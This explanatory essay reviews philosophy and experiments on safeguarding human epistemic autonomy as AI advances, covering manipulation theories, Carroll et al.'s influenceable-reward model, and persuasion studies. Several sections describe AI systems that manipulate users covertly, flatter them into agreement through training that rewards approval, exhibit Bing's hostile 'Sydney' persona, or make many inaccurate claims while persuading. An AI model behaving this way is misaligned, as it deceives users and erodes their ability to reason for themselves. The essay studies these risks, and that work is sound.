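# Safeguards for human epistemic autonomy during a prolonged transition to advanced AI

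## What needs protecting while value questions stay open

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs and values through their own reasoning, with access to reasons they can check. People increasingly read, write and make up their minds with the help of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so philosophers, AI researchers and lawmakers have proposed safeguards for this ability. The proposals cover rules against manipulation, the design of the assistants, and a legal right to a mind free from interference.

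Protecting human epistemic autonomy is especially important to people who want humanity to get safely through the transition to advanced AI before deciding what it ultimately values and what the long future is for. The transition is the period, possibly decades long, between today's AI and a settled world with AI far more capable than people. Their plan can work only if people are still able to think such questions through after spending the whole transition talking to persuasive AI systems.

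### Deferral and the long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed the best-known form of deferral, the "long reflection". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), quoted and explained in MichaelA's *What is existential security?* (2020), sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and finally works to achieve its potential. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained that security comes first because a civilisation safe from catastrophe has time to work out how best to use its future and can then do it. Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill), according to the Effective Altruism Forum's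 entry *Long reflection*.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, he describes a waystation, a state of society from which people could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what it looks like. He compares it to being a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

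The argument for deferral has four steps:

1. People do not know what is ultimately valuable.
2. If a society settles the question early and gets it wrong, advanced technology could make the mistake very hard to undo.
3. People should therefore keep options open and leave the question to those who will have more time and knowledge.
4. The answer will then be only as good as the reflective capacity of those later people, that is, the skills, habits, time and social conditions they need to examine their own values.

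MacAskill supports the claim of ignorance with the history of utopian writing. Successive generations have felt sure what a perfect society would look like, but many of the utopias they described now read as dystopias.

Settling value questions early risks lock-in, a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but hardly changes once it sets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI might cause lock-in. A regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, which would never waver as human officials do. Two powers could bind their automated militaries to a treaty that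 would persist even if both came to regret it. Believers might one day alter their own minds, or their children's, to make a change of faith far less likely.

The Crooked Timber reviewer considers it contentious both that society is especially plastic now and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. Another review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, points out that openness is itself a value, often a controversial one, which future people might regret inheriting. It still concludes that openness is the most prudent choice. That seems right, but because openness is a value, deferral is not neutral between all the values people hold.

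In the Forethought essay, MacAskill counts people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values among the conditions that might help a society steer well, along with public debate in which better arguments win out over time. But the people doing this reflecting will already have lived through the transition, which may be fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In that paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which problems can wait until people have aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and acts in human interests. Protecting epistemic autonomy does not seem to be one of them, since people would need that autonomy to judge the help they got.

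### Competence, and values that are one's own

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the mental abilities a person needs to judge and decide well. Authenticity means that the values behind the judgement are the person's own, not the product of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. Their paper is about skilled work such as medicine and finance, but the division also fits beliefs and values in general.

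Suppose a woman lets an assistant tell her for years which news reports to believe. By the time it badly misjudges one, she has lost the competence to recognize an unreliable story herself. Or suppose a father asks an assistant about raising his children most evenings for a year, and ends the year caring more about their marks than their friendships, which he didn't before. He might have welcomed the change if he had noticed it and thought it over, but he never noticed it.

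The father's case depends on a condition proposed by Buijsman and colleagues. They argue that a person must at least be able to notice that their values have shifted, because otherwise they cannot ask whether the shift fits who they are. They offer this as a minimum and admit that philosophers agree on little beyond it. The condition usefully allows values to change, even under influence, as long as the person can examine the change.

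Some loss of competence is harmless. Few people miss the mental arithmetic that calculators replaced, and a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better code with an assistant than before. Buijsman and colleagues think unnoticed changes in values are more serious. People can often regain a lost skill with practice, and sometimes simply by no longer having the AI. Someone whose values have changed cannot so easily tell what they have lost, and may resist changing back because they now judge by their new values.

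### Four routes of loss

The most familiar route is deliberate persuasion, in which someone uses AI to move people towards a belief, a product or a party. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that perhaps ten billion dollars a year already goes to propaganda and hundreds of billions to digital advertising. Because persuasion includes honest argument, the worry is about manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning (philosophers disagree on whether it has to be intentional). The opposite danger is that people, who are often hard to persuade already, might become harder still in a world full of skilled AI persuaders, to the point of ignoring good arguments and important discoveries. They would then be no better placed to reflect than people who are easily persuaded of anything.

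An AI assistant can be slanted without anyone intending it, and people can absorb the slant without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts on whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts tended to favour the same side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it went against it. The experimenters had planted the slant, so the result does not show how slanted commercial assistants are. On that question, Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT's answers tended to align with American norms and values, which would put users from other cultures at greater risk of adopting values that do not fit them.

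Relying on AI can also erode people's skills, even when its output has no slant. Students who reviewed each other's work with an AI tool gave concrete, relevant suggestions, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the tool was removed. Doctors have reported less confidence in their own diagnoses after relying on AI, and auditors who worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than colleagues of similar experience. Buijsman and colleagues suggest why users may not notice the decline. Unlike a broken shovel, an AI system usually gives no sign that it is failing, so its users get little practice in knowing when to doubt it. This evidence is uneven, though. The student study did not look at long-term effects, and lower confidence is not the same as lower ability. All of these tasks also have fairly clear standards of success, so whether moral reasoning declines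 in the same way is an open question.

The last route is convergence, in which everyone comes to rely on the same few systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them in their output, and then learn again from people who have absorbed the repetition. The study tested part of this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI, and found sudden, lasting drops in the conceptual diversity of users' messages after the release of new GPT versions. The drops are consistent with the loop, but they could also reflect a change in who was using the systems or for what, and narrower prompts don't necessarily mean narrower values. Convergence would still matter even if each user reasoned well, because a population that consults one source loses the disagreements that expose errors.

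The routes can also combine. Someone who has stopped practising judgement is less likely to notice a slant, and a slant in one dominant system reaches everyone who uses it at once.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how such losses could become permanent without a hostile AI or a coordinated bid for power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But the systems have also needed human labour and thought to run, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than it appears to. A state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep their loyalty.

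As AI takes over the work, that reason weakens. Firms and governments that insist on human involvement fall behind those that do not. Problems in one system then spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. Eventually, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

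The cultural part of the argument bears most directly on epistemic autonomy. Ideas have always needed human minds to carry them. Some harmful ones spread anyway, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, ideas could spread without benefiting any human carrier. AI could also generate and test new variants faster than societies learn to resist the harmful ones. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting.

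Human culture as a whole could become marginal while remaining lively, and people might not object because much would seem to be going well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways have richer means of expression than ever but little influence in the states around them.

These arguments are conceptual, with a few illustrations, and others see the prospects differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall, through better fact-checking and forecasting, and they assume that users in an open market will prefer honest models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) likewise suggests that AI agents could protect people against some manipulation and deception. The market argument holds only to the extent that users can tell an honest assistant from an agreeable one, and sycophancy,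 the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users, makes that harder. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long halt would therefore weaken the scenario, but the case for safeguards requires only the more modest claim that ordinary commercial use could change how people think without anyone having chosen the change.

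### Why the length of the transition matters

Ord calculates that a 1% risk of extinction per century, though it sounds small, would give humanity only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never going extinct would be above 90%. A small erosion of reflective capacity could accumulate in the same way if nothing repaired it. Unlike extinction, this erosion can be reversed, because lost skills can return and shifts in opinion can cancel out, so the danger is greatest where the shifts all run in one direction.

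The economist Robin Hanson, excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, argues that many small local choices are correlated, and that within a few decades they often add up to changes people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. He means this as an objection to the long reflection, since preventing such drift for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. If people everywhere used the same few AI systems, their choices would presumably become more correlated. Hanson's argument also implies that safeguards shouldn't try to freeze values, because the attempt would be both oppressive and futile.

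Freezing people's values would not be desirable either. Kulveit and colleagues concede that what people want is largely a product of their culture, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Change is not harmful in itself, but the people who have to judge whether a change was considered or induced will have lived through it themselves. A researcher thirty years into the transition would judge changes in values by standards that had also changed, and would have few unaffected people for comparison.

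### The safeguards, and what could count as evidence for them

Seven kinds of safeguard address these dangers. Limits on manipulation forbid companies and governments to use AI to bypass people's reasoning or exploit weaknesses in it. Notice and consent means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them, and sometimes letting them refuse. Some designers build assistants that make users reason, for instance by asking for their own view before answering. Monitoring uses surveys and usage records to look for value shifts, which are measurable changes in what a population considers good, right or important. Rights of the mind would give individuals a legal claim against interference with their thinking. Platform regulation requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the harm they do to society. Finally, rules that keep many AI providers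 in business are meant to stop any single slant from reaching everyone.

The evidence for and against these safeguards is of several kinds. Conceptual argument can establish what would count as a loss and whether a safeguard addresses it, but not how often the loss occurs. Experiments can isolate cause and effect, though mostly over minutes or weeks and on questions narrower than a person's deepest commitments. Observation of real use covers longer periods and more people, but it mixes the influence of AI with everything else that changed in those years. Official documents, such as statutes and companies' risk frameworks, record what an institution has required or promised, but other evidence is needed to show whether anyone complied and whether it helped.

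## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Most of these safeguards require a way to distinguish fair influence from unfair influence. A ban on manipulation, such as the European Union's, depends on this distinction, and so does judging whether something went wrong when a population's values have shifted. Philosophers mostly agree that giving people good reasons is fair and that coercing them is not. They disagree about the many kinds of influence in between, which include much advertising, flattery and nagging.

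### What makes influence manipulative

One common idea is that manipulation, unlike rational persuasion, influences people by bypassing their reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where an unnoticed message makes viewers drink Coke. This account helps explain why manipulation seems disrespectful, since the manipulator operates the target like a device. But it doesn't fit guilt trips and peer pressure, because their targets usually think about them a good deal. Broadening it to cover every non-rational influence would wrongly count graphic smoking warnings and dressing smartly for an interview as manipulation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo suggests instead that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, causing them to respond badly. That fits guilt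 trips better, though it leaves open which reasons count.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The paper argues that people live among countless influences and still govern themselves because they can usually notice an influence and allow for it, which they cannot do when it is hidden. This account suits digital technology especially well, since people stop noticing the tools they use every day. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation in much the same way.

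A teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, which makes nagging an obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that most apparent cases of open manipulation are failed attempts at hidden manipulation, but that is hard to believe of nagging. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the more modest position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes misleads.

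Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he feeds Othello false suspicions and stokes his jealousy. The account has the merit of covering both lies and emotional manipulation without condemning all appeals to emotion, since fear of a real danger is appropriate. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account but argues that it fails, because some manipulation, such as peer pressure, need not involve a trick. Noggle replies in a 2025 book that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake.

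According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen thinks cases of manipulation merely resemble one another to varying degrees, with no clear boundary, while Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation. Sunstein's position seems more useful for safeguards, but a rough definition works best on flagrant cases, and the cases that matter for a long transition may be subtler.

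### Systems that nobody told to manipulate

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with a purpose. But an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest could easily end up using tricks that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into four parts that researchers can examine separately.

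| Part | Question | How to investigate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does training reward the system for changing people? | Trace the routes from its actions to its reward | A system may not act on an incentive, or may learn manipulation from its training data without one |
| Intent | Does it behave as if planning for an effect on people? | Change the circumstances and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Its goals and its model of the world are often not open to inspection |
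| Covertness | How unaware are people of what it is doing to them? | Ask them, or test how well they understand the system | Asking can prompt people to say yes, and even the designers may not understand the system |
| Harm | Would people have been better off without its action? | Compare them with how they would have changed anyway | People change without AI too, often for the better |

This gives developers and auditors something to measure, but it is not a definition. Carroll and colleagues say that no consensus definition of manipulation exists. Attributing "intent" to a system here does not imply that it is conscious or excuse its designers.

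Michael Klenk's account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes even less about the manipulator's mind. Klenk regards manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows people any reasons. A designer who is careless about how a system influences its users could then be responsible for manipulation that nobody planned.

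### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm comes from how the persuader went about it, and outcome harm comes from what the person then believed or did. On the paper's account, manipulation always involves process harm because it damages the person's ability to decide. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone might give excellent reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

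They recommend that developers pay more attention to process harm, partly because people agree more about which processes are harmful than about which outcomes are. A calorie-counting habit can help one person and harm another, but few people defend exploiting someone's biases to instil it. Susser and colleagues argue that even benevolent manipulation is harmful. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but might also wonder uneasily what had happened to them.

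*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to that paper, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. That seems fair, since a manipulative advertisement for shoes may leave someone's capacity to reason about their life unchanged.

### A year of true arguments

The accounts conflict on a case that involves no lies. Suppose an AI assistant has millions of users, who in January are evenly divided on whether it is wrong to eat animals. The assistant never exaggerates or flatters. When the subject comes up, it offers a true and relevant argument, chosen with superhuman skill for the person it is talking to. By December, most of its users think that eating animals is wrong.

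The users thought about the arguments and changed their minds because of them, so nothing here bypasses reason. On Renzo's version, there is room for an objection only if the selection of arguments made people respond badly to the reasons there are, for instance because the assistant held back good arguments on the other side.

On the hidden-influence account, whether the assistant is manipulating its users depends largely on what they know. They can see every argument, but they may not know that the assistant is steering them, or that it chose an argument because people like them tend to give way to it. The steering is then covert, and it is manipulation if it also exploits a weakness and someone intended it. If the assistant had explained its aim and method in January, the objection would largely disappear, even if just as many users had changed their minds. This makes the account awkward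 for anyone concerned with what a whole society will believe at the end of the transition.

Trickery is harder to assess. Even when every argument is true, someone who has heard forty good arguments for one side and two for the other may get a false impression of how the arguments balance. On an open question, nobody knows how they really balance, so nobody can tell whether the impression is false. Some versions of the account avoid this problem by counting it as a trick to present a case as stronger than one believes it to be. But it is unclear what it would mean for an assistant to believe a case is weak, and a zealot who sincerely believed an overstated case would not count as tricking anyone.

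Klenk's account probably fits the case best. An assistant that picks arguments purely for their effect is using reasons only as a means of influence, even if a filter ensures that they are all true. If it picked them to show users what bears on the question, it would sometimes, over the year, raise the best argument for the position the user was leaving, and developers could test for that.

Under the four-part analysis, an evaluator can check whether training rewarded the assistant for winning agreement, whether it switches arguments when a user resists, and whether users know what it is doing. Harm is harder to assess, because someone would have to decide whether people are better off believing that it is wrong to eat animals, which brings back the open question of whether it is wrong.

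El-Sayed and colleagues would presumably find little process harm. They class relevant facts and sound reasoning as rational persuasion, and think that tailoring an argument to its audience does little harm in itself. But they list cherry-picking among the features that can make AI persuasion harmful, so a one-sided selection might count against the assistant.

There is also a good case for not restricting the assistant. People ought to change their minds when they meet good arguments, and a rule against skilful use of true ones would apply to the best teachers. The convergence in users' views is still troubling, because society loses a useful disagreement however well each user reasoned. The accounts of manipulation concern what one party does to another, so they do not cover this loss. Any reason to prevent it has to come from elsewhere, such as the value of having many independent sources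 of argument.

### Asking the person afterwards

One could also judge influence by asking the people it changed instead of examining the method. On the endorsement test, influence is fair if the person would approve of it on reflection. Much of the test's appeal is that it allows values to change and makes the individual the judge. It also fits a common view of autonomy, shared by Susser and colleagues, that people's values are their own if they would endorse them after critical reflection.

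Unfortunately, the influence may have changed the person who approves it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show this problem with a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of this kind score every action by one fixed reward function, a rule that gives points according to what the person wants. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

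In the paper's main example, an AI can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Under Bob's original values, each round in which the AI does nothing is worth 10 points and each round of influence is worth −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, a round of doing nothing would be worth −100 under his new values and a round of influence would be worth 100. With one round a month, the totals for a year are as follows.

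| Whose values score the year | AI influences Bob every month | AI does nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bob's original values | −1,200 | 120 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | 1,200 | −1,200 |
| Whatever values Bob has at the end of the year | 1,200 | 120 |
| Whatever values Bob has at the start of each month | 1,000 | 120 |

The influence is a disaster by Bob's original values, but by his later values it would be a disaster to leave him alone. Asking him in December doesn't settle the matter, because he will approve of what the AI did whether it influenced him or not. Both policies therefore pass the endorsement test. A system that maximised Bob's final approval would choose to influence him, because he approves more strongly once he is a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a standard way of training language models, in which people compare answers after reading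 them, resembles this kind of scoring, and that sycophancy may be one result.

It is debatable whether points from different versions of a person can be compared. The bottom two rows depend on such comparisons, but the flip between the top two rows does not, because each uses a single set of values throughout.

The year of true arguments can produce the same table, since a committed meat-eater might dread becoming a vegetarian and then be grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues give a more sympathetic example with identical numbers. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more nudging. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. If they are right to, no general formula based on the scores alone can get both cases right, because the scores leave out whatever makes the cases different.

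### Ways out and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose values an AI should serve, including the two in the bottom rows of the table. They find that every rule either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The simplest fix is for the AI to follow a person's original values. This protects Bob if the AI meets him before the conspiracy theorists do. If he is already a believer, the AI will try to keep him one, even when he begins to doubt. The rule therefore locks in existing values, which is what a society that wants to leave value questions open hoped to avoid. It also does not reliably prevent influence. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it even though he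 was unhappy.

Another rule scores the AI by the values people would have had without it. This rule allows for values that would have developed anyway, but gives the AI no credit for helping people develop better ones. Someone also has to estimate what people's values would have been without the AI. A comparison group might make that possible soon after an assistant's release, but is unlikely to do so decades into the transition.

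A stricter rule forbids the AI to alter the course of people's values at all. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this rule allowed was to do nothing. A less drastic option is to make the AI short-sighted, so that it considers only its next action. This removes the incentive to influence people gradually for a later benefit. But clickbait gets results immediately, so a short-sighted system still has an incentive to use it. Short-sighted systems are also less capable.

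Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, instead appeals to an idealised version of the person, and proposes that an AI's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. This is closest to what people usually mean by "on reflection", and it avoids the circularity, because an AI cannot tamper with a hypothetical person. But nobody can consult that person either, so someone has to decide what they know and how they reason. On a moral question that decision may settle the answer, which arguably makes drawing the line a form of control over values.

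Carroll and colleagues propose a unanimity rule, under which an AI may influence someone only if every version of that person whom its actions could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The rule might well allow a maths tutor, since the student is likely to welcome the knowledge both before and after learning it. But it forbids both nudging Diana and influencing Bob, and in the year of true arguments, a single reluctant meat-eating self would be enough to rule out the influence.

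The model also leaves out people's opinions about how they change. A person can think that eating meat is fine and still want to hear the best arguments against it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people evaluate the change itself as well as the states before and after. Bob could then say in advance that he is willing to be changed by good evidence but not by evidence selected to convert him. His earlier self would still have authority, but over how his mind is changed instead of what he concludes, which seems much easier to justify. This would work only if Bob, or someone he trusts, could tell which method the AI was using.

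## Experiments on how far AI conversations change opinions

Experiments can measure how strong an influence is, though not whether it is fair. In most of them, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group talks to an AI that tries to change their minds about an issue such as rent control, while the other talks to an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement about rent control from 0 to 100. If the first group averages 59 and the second averages 50, the effect is 9 points.

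Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the difference should come from the conversation and not from the kind of people who like to debate chatbots. But the average doesn't show how the change was distributed. An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 9 points, or that one person in ten moved by 90 points and nobody else moved.

### From conspiracy theories to elections

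In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found an early sign that conversations with AI could have lasting effects on opinions. They had GPT-4 argue with people about conspiracy theories, tailoring its case to each person, and belief in the theories fell and stayed lower. A review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations about conspiracy theories. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions in a group are spread.) Few people would object to this use of persuasion, but it might also work for less worthy purposes.

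*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations about candidates in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, they put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

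Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Among Canadians who talked to a model supporting Mark Carney, the share intending to vote for him rose by about 5 percentage points. They were about 8 points more likely to say they would vote for him than Canadians who talked to a model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre, but this second figure compares two groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions. The largest shifts, above 10 points, came from an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American reported that this experiment had 500 participants. The shifts may have been larger because people probably hold weaker views about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

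### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The study was large enough for the researchers to compare the features that people have blamed for AI's persuasive power. The table shows how many points each feature added and how large the effect was without it.

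| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of many draft replies, in openly available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method in leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
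| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, seems to affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small model that can run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, which matched the older version of GPT-4o.

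Personalisation added little persuasive effect, whether the researchers put the person's views in the prompt or trained the model on personal details. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the top row of the table. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), however, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had information about its opponents, according to the summary in Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. This result compares GPT-4 with human debaters rather than with the same model without the information. The larger study should probably carry more weight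 on whether the information itself makes a model more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining every feature that made the AI more persuasive would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### More facts, and more of them wrong

Telling the model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than any of the psychological strategies in the study. Two of those strategies, moral reframing (putting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences), were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of these claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between versions of the experiment.

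Some of this evidence is correlational, since telling a model to use facts may change its replies in other ways too. Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by telling some models to avoid facts. In Canada, that reduced the increase in support for Poilievre from about 7 points to 2.5. The difference was not statistically significant for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. Facts clearly help in some cases but may not always be necessary.

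The most persuasive models also made more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setups, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

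The errors do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims, which means a developer could in principle reduce them without making the model less persuasive. Even then, epistemic autonomy requires reasons that people can check, and hardly anyone can check 22 claims during a conversation.

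The size of an effect in points also doesn't show whether opinions changed for the better. *DeliberationBench* (2026) addresses this by comparing opinion changes after AI conversations with those in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens learn about an issue and discuss it with one another. If an AI moves people in the same direction as these discussions do, that is somewhat reassuring, at least on issues for which such a poll exists.

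### Actions and opinions

Conversations with AI can change what people do, which opinion surveys don't measure. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

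The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, although it still added 16 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. Much of the effect on behaviour may therefore come from prompting people to act on views they already hold, which threatens their reasoning less. Signing a petition is also easy, and actions that demand more of people might be harder to bring about.

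### Slanted help with writing

In all of these experiments the AI argued a case, but a slanted tool can shift opinions even when its user only wants help with a paragraph. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), mentioned earlier, tested slanted writing assistants in an experiment with 1,506 participants. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that supported its slant, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023).

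A 2026 study with 2,582 people extended the result to autocomplete suggestions on a wider range of issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text.

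*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with AI react to the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for their own. They may judge each suggestion sensibly and still never reach the thoughts they would have had alone. Writing with AI could also affect more people than political conversation with it does, because many people who would never debate policy with a chatbot use one to write.

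### Moral judgements and values

Deferral is about values, but few experiments measure them. Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued for a stricter or more lenient view, and four with a neutral chatbot. Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and were 4.7 two weeks later. They fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations.

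These results are striking, but the sample was small, and the figures for strictness came from only 26 people. The chatbot always argued for raising low ratings and lowering high ones. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when someone asks again, so drift alone could explain such changes. The neutral condition would show little of this drift because its ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this explanation out. They also infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which is rather indirect evidence.

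In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether an AI influences people when it is not trying to persuade them. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Most participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything or promote any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

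Afterwards, a standard questionnaire showed that people who had talked to an AI gave more weight to personal values, especially success and status, relative to social ones such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.3 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale, and in the same direction for all three models. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people worked on without AI in the same half-hour session.

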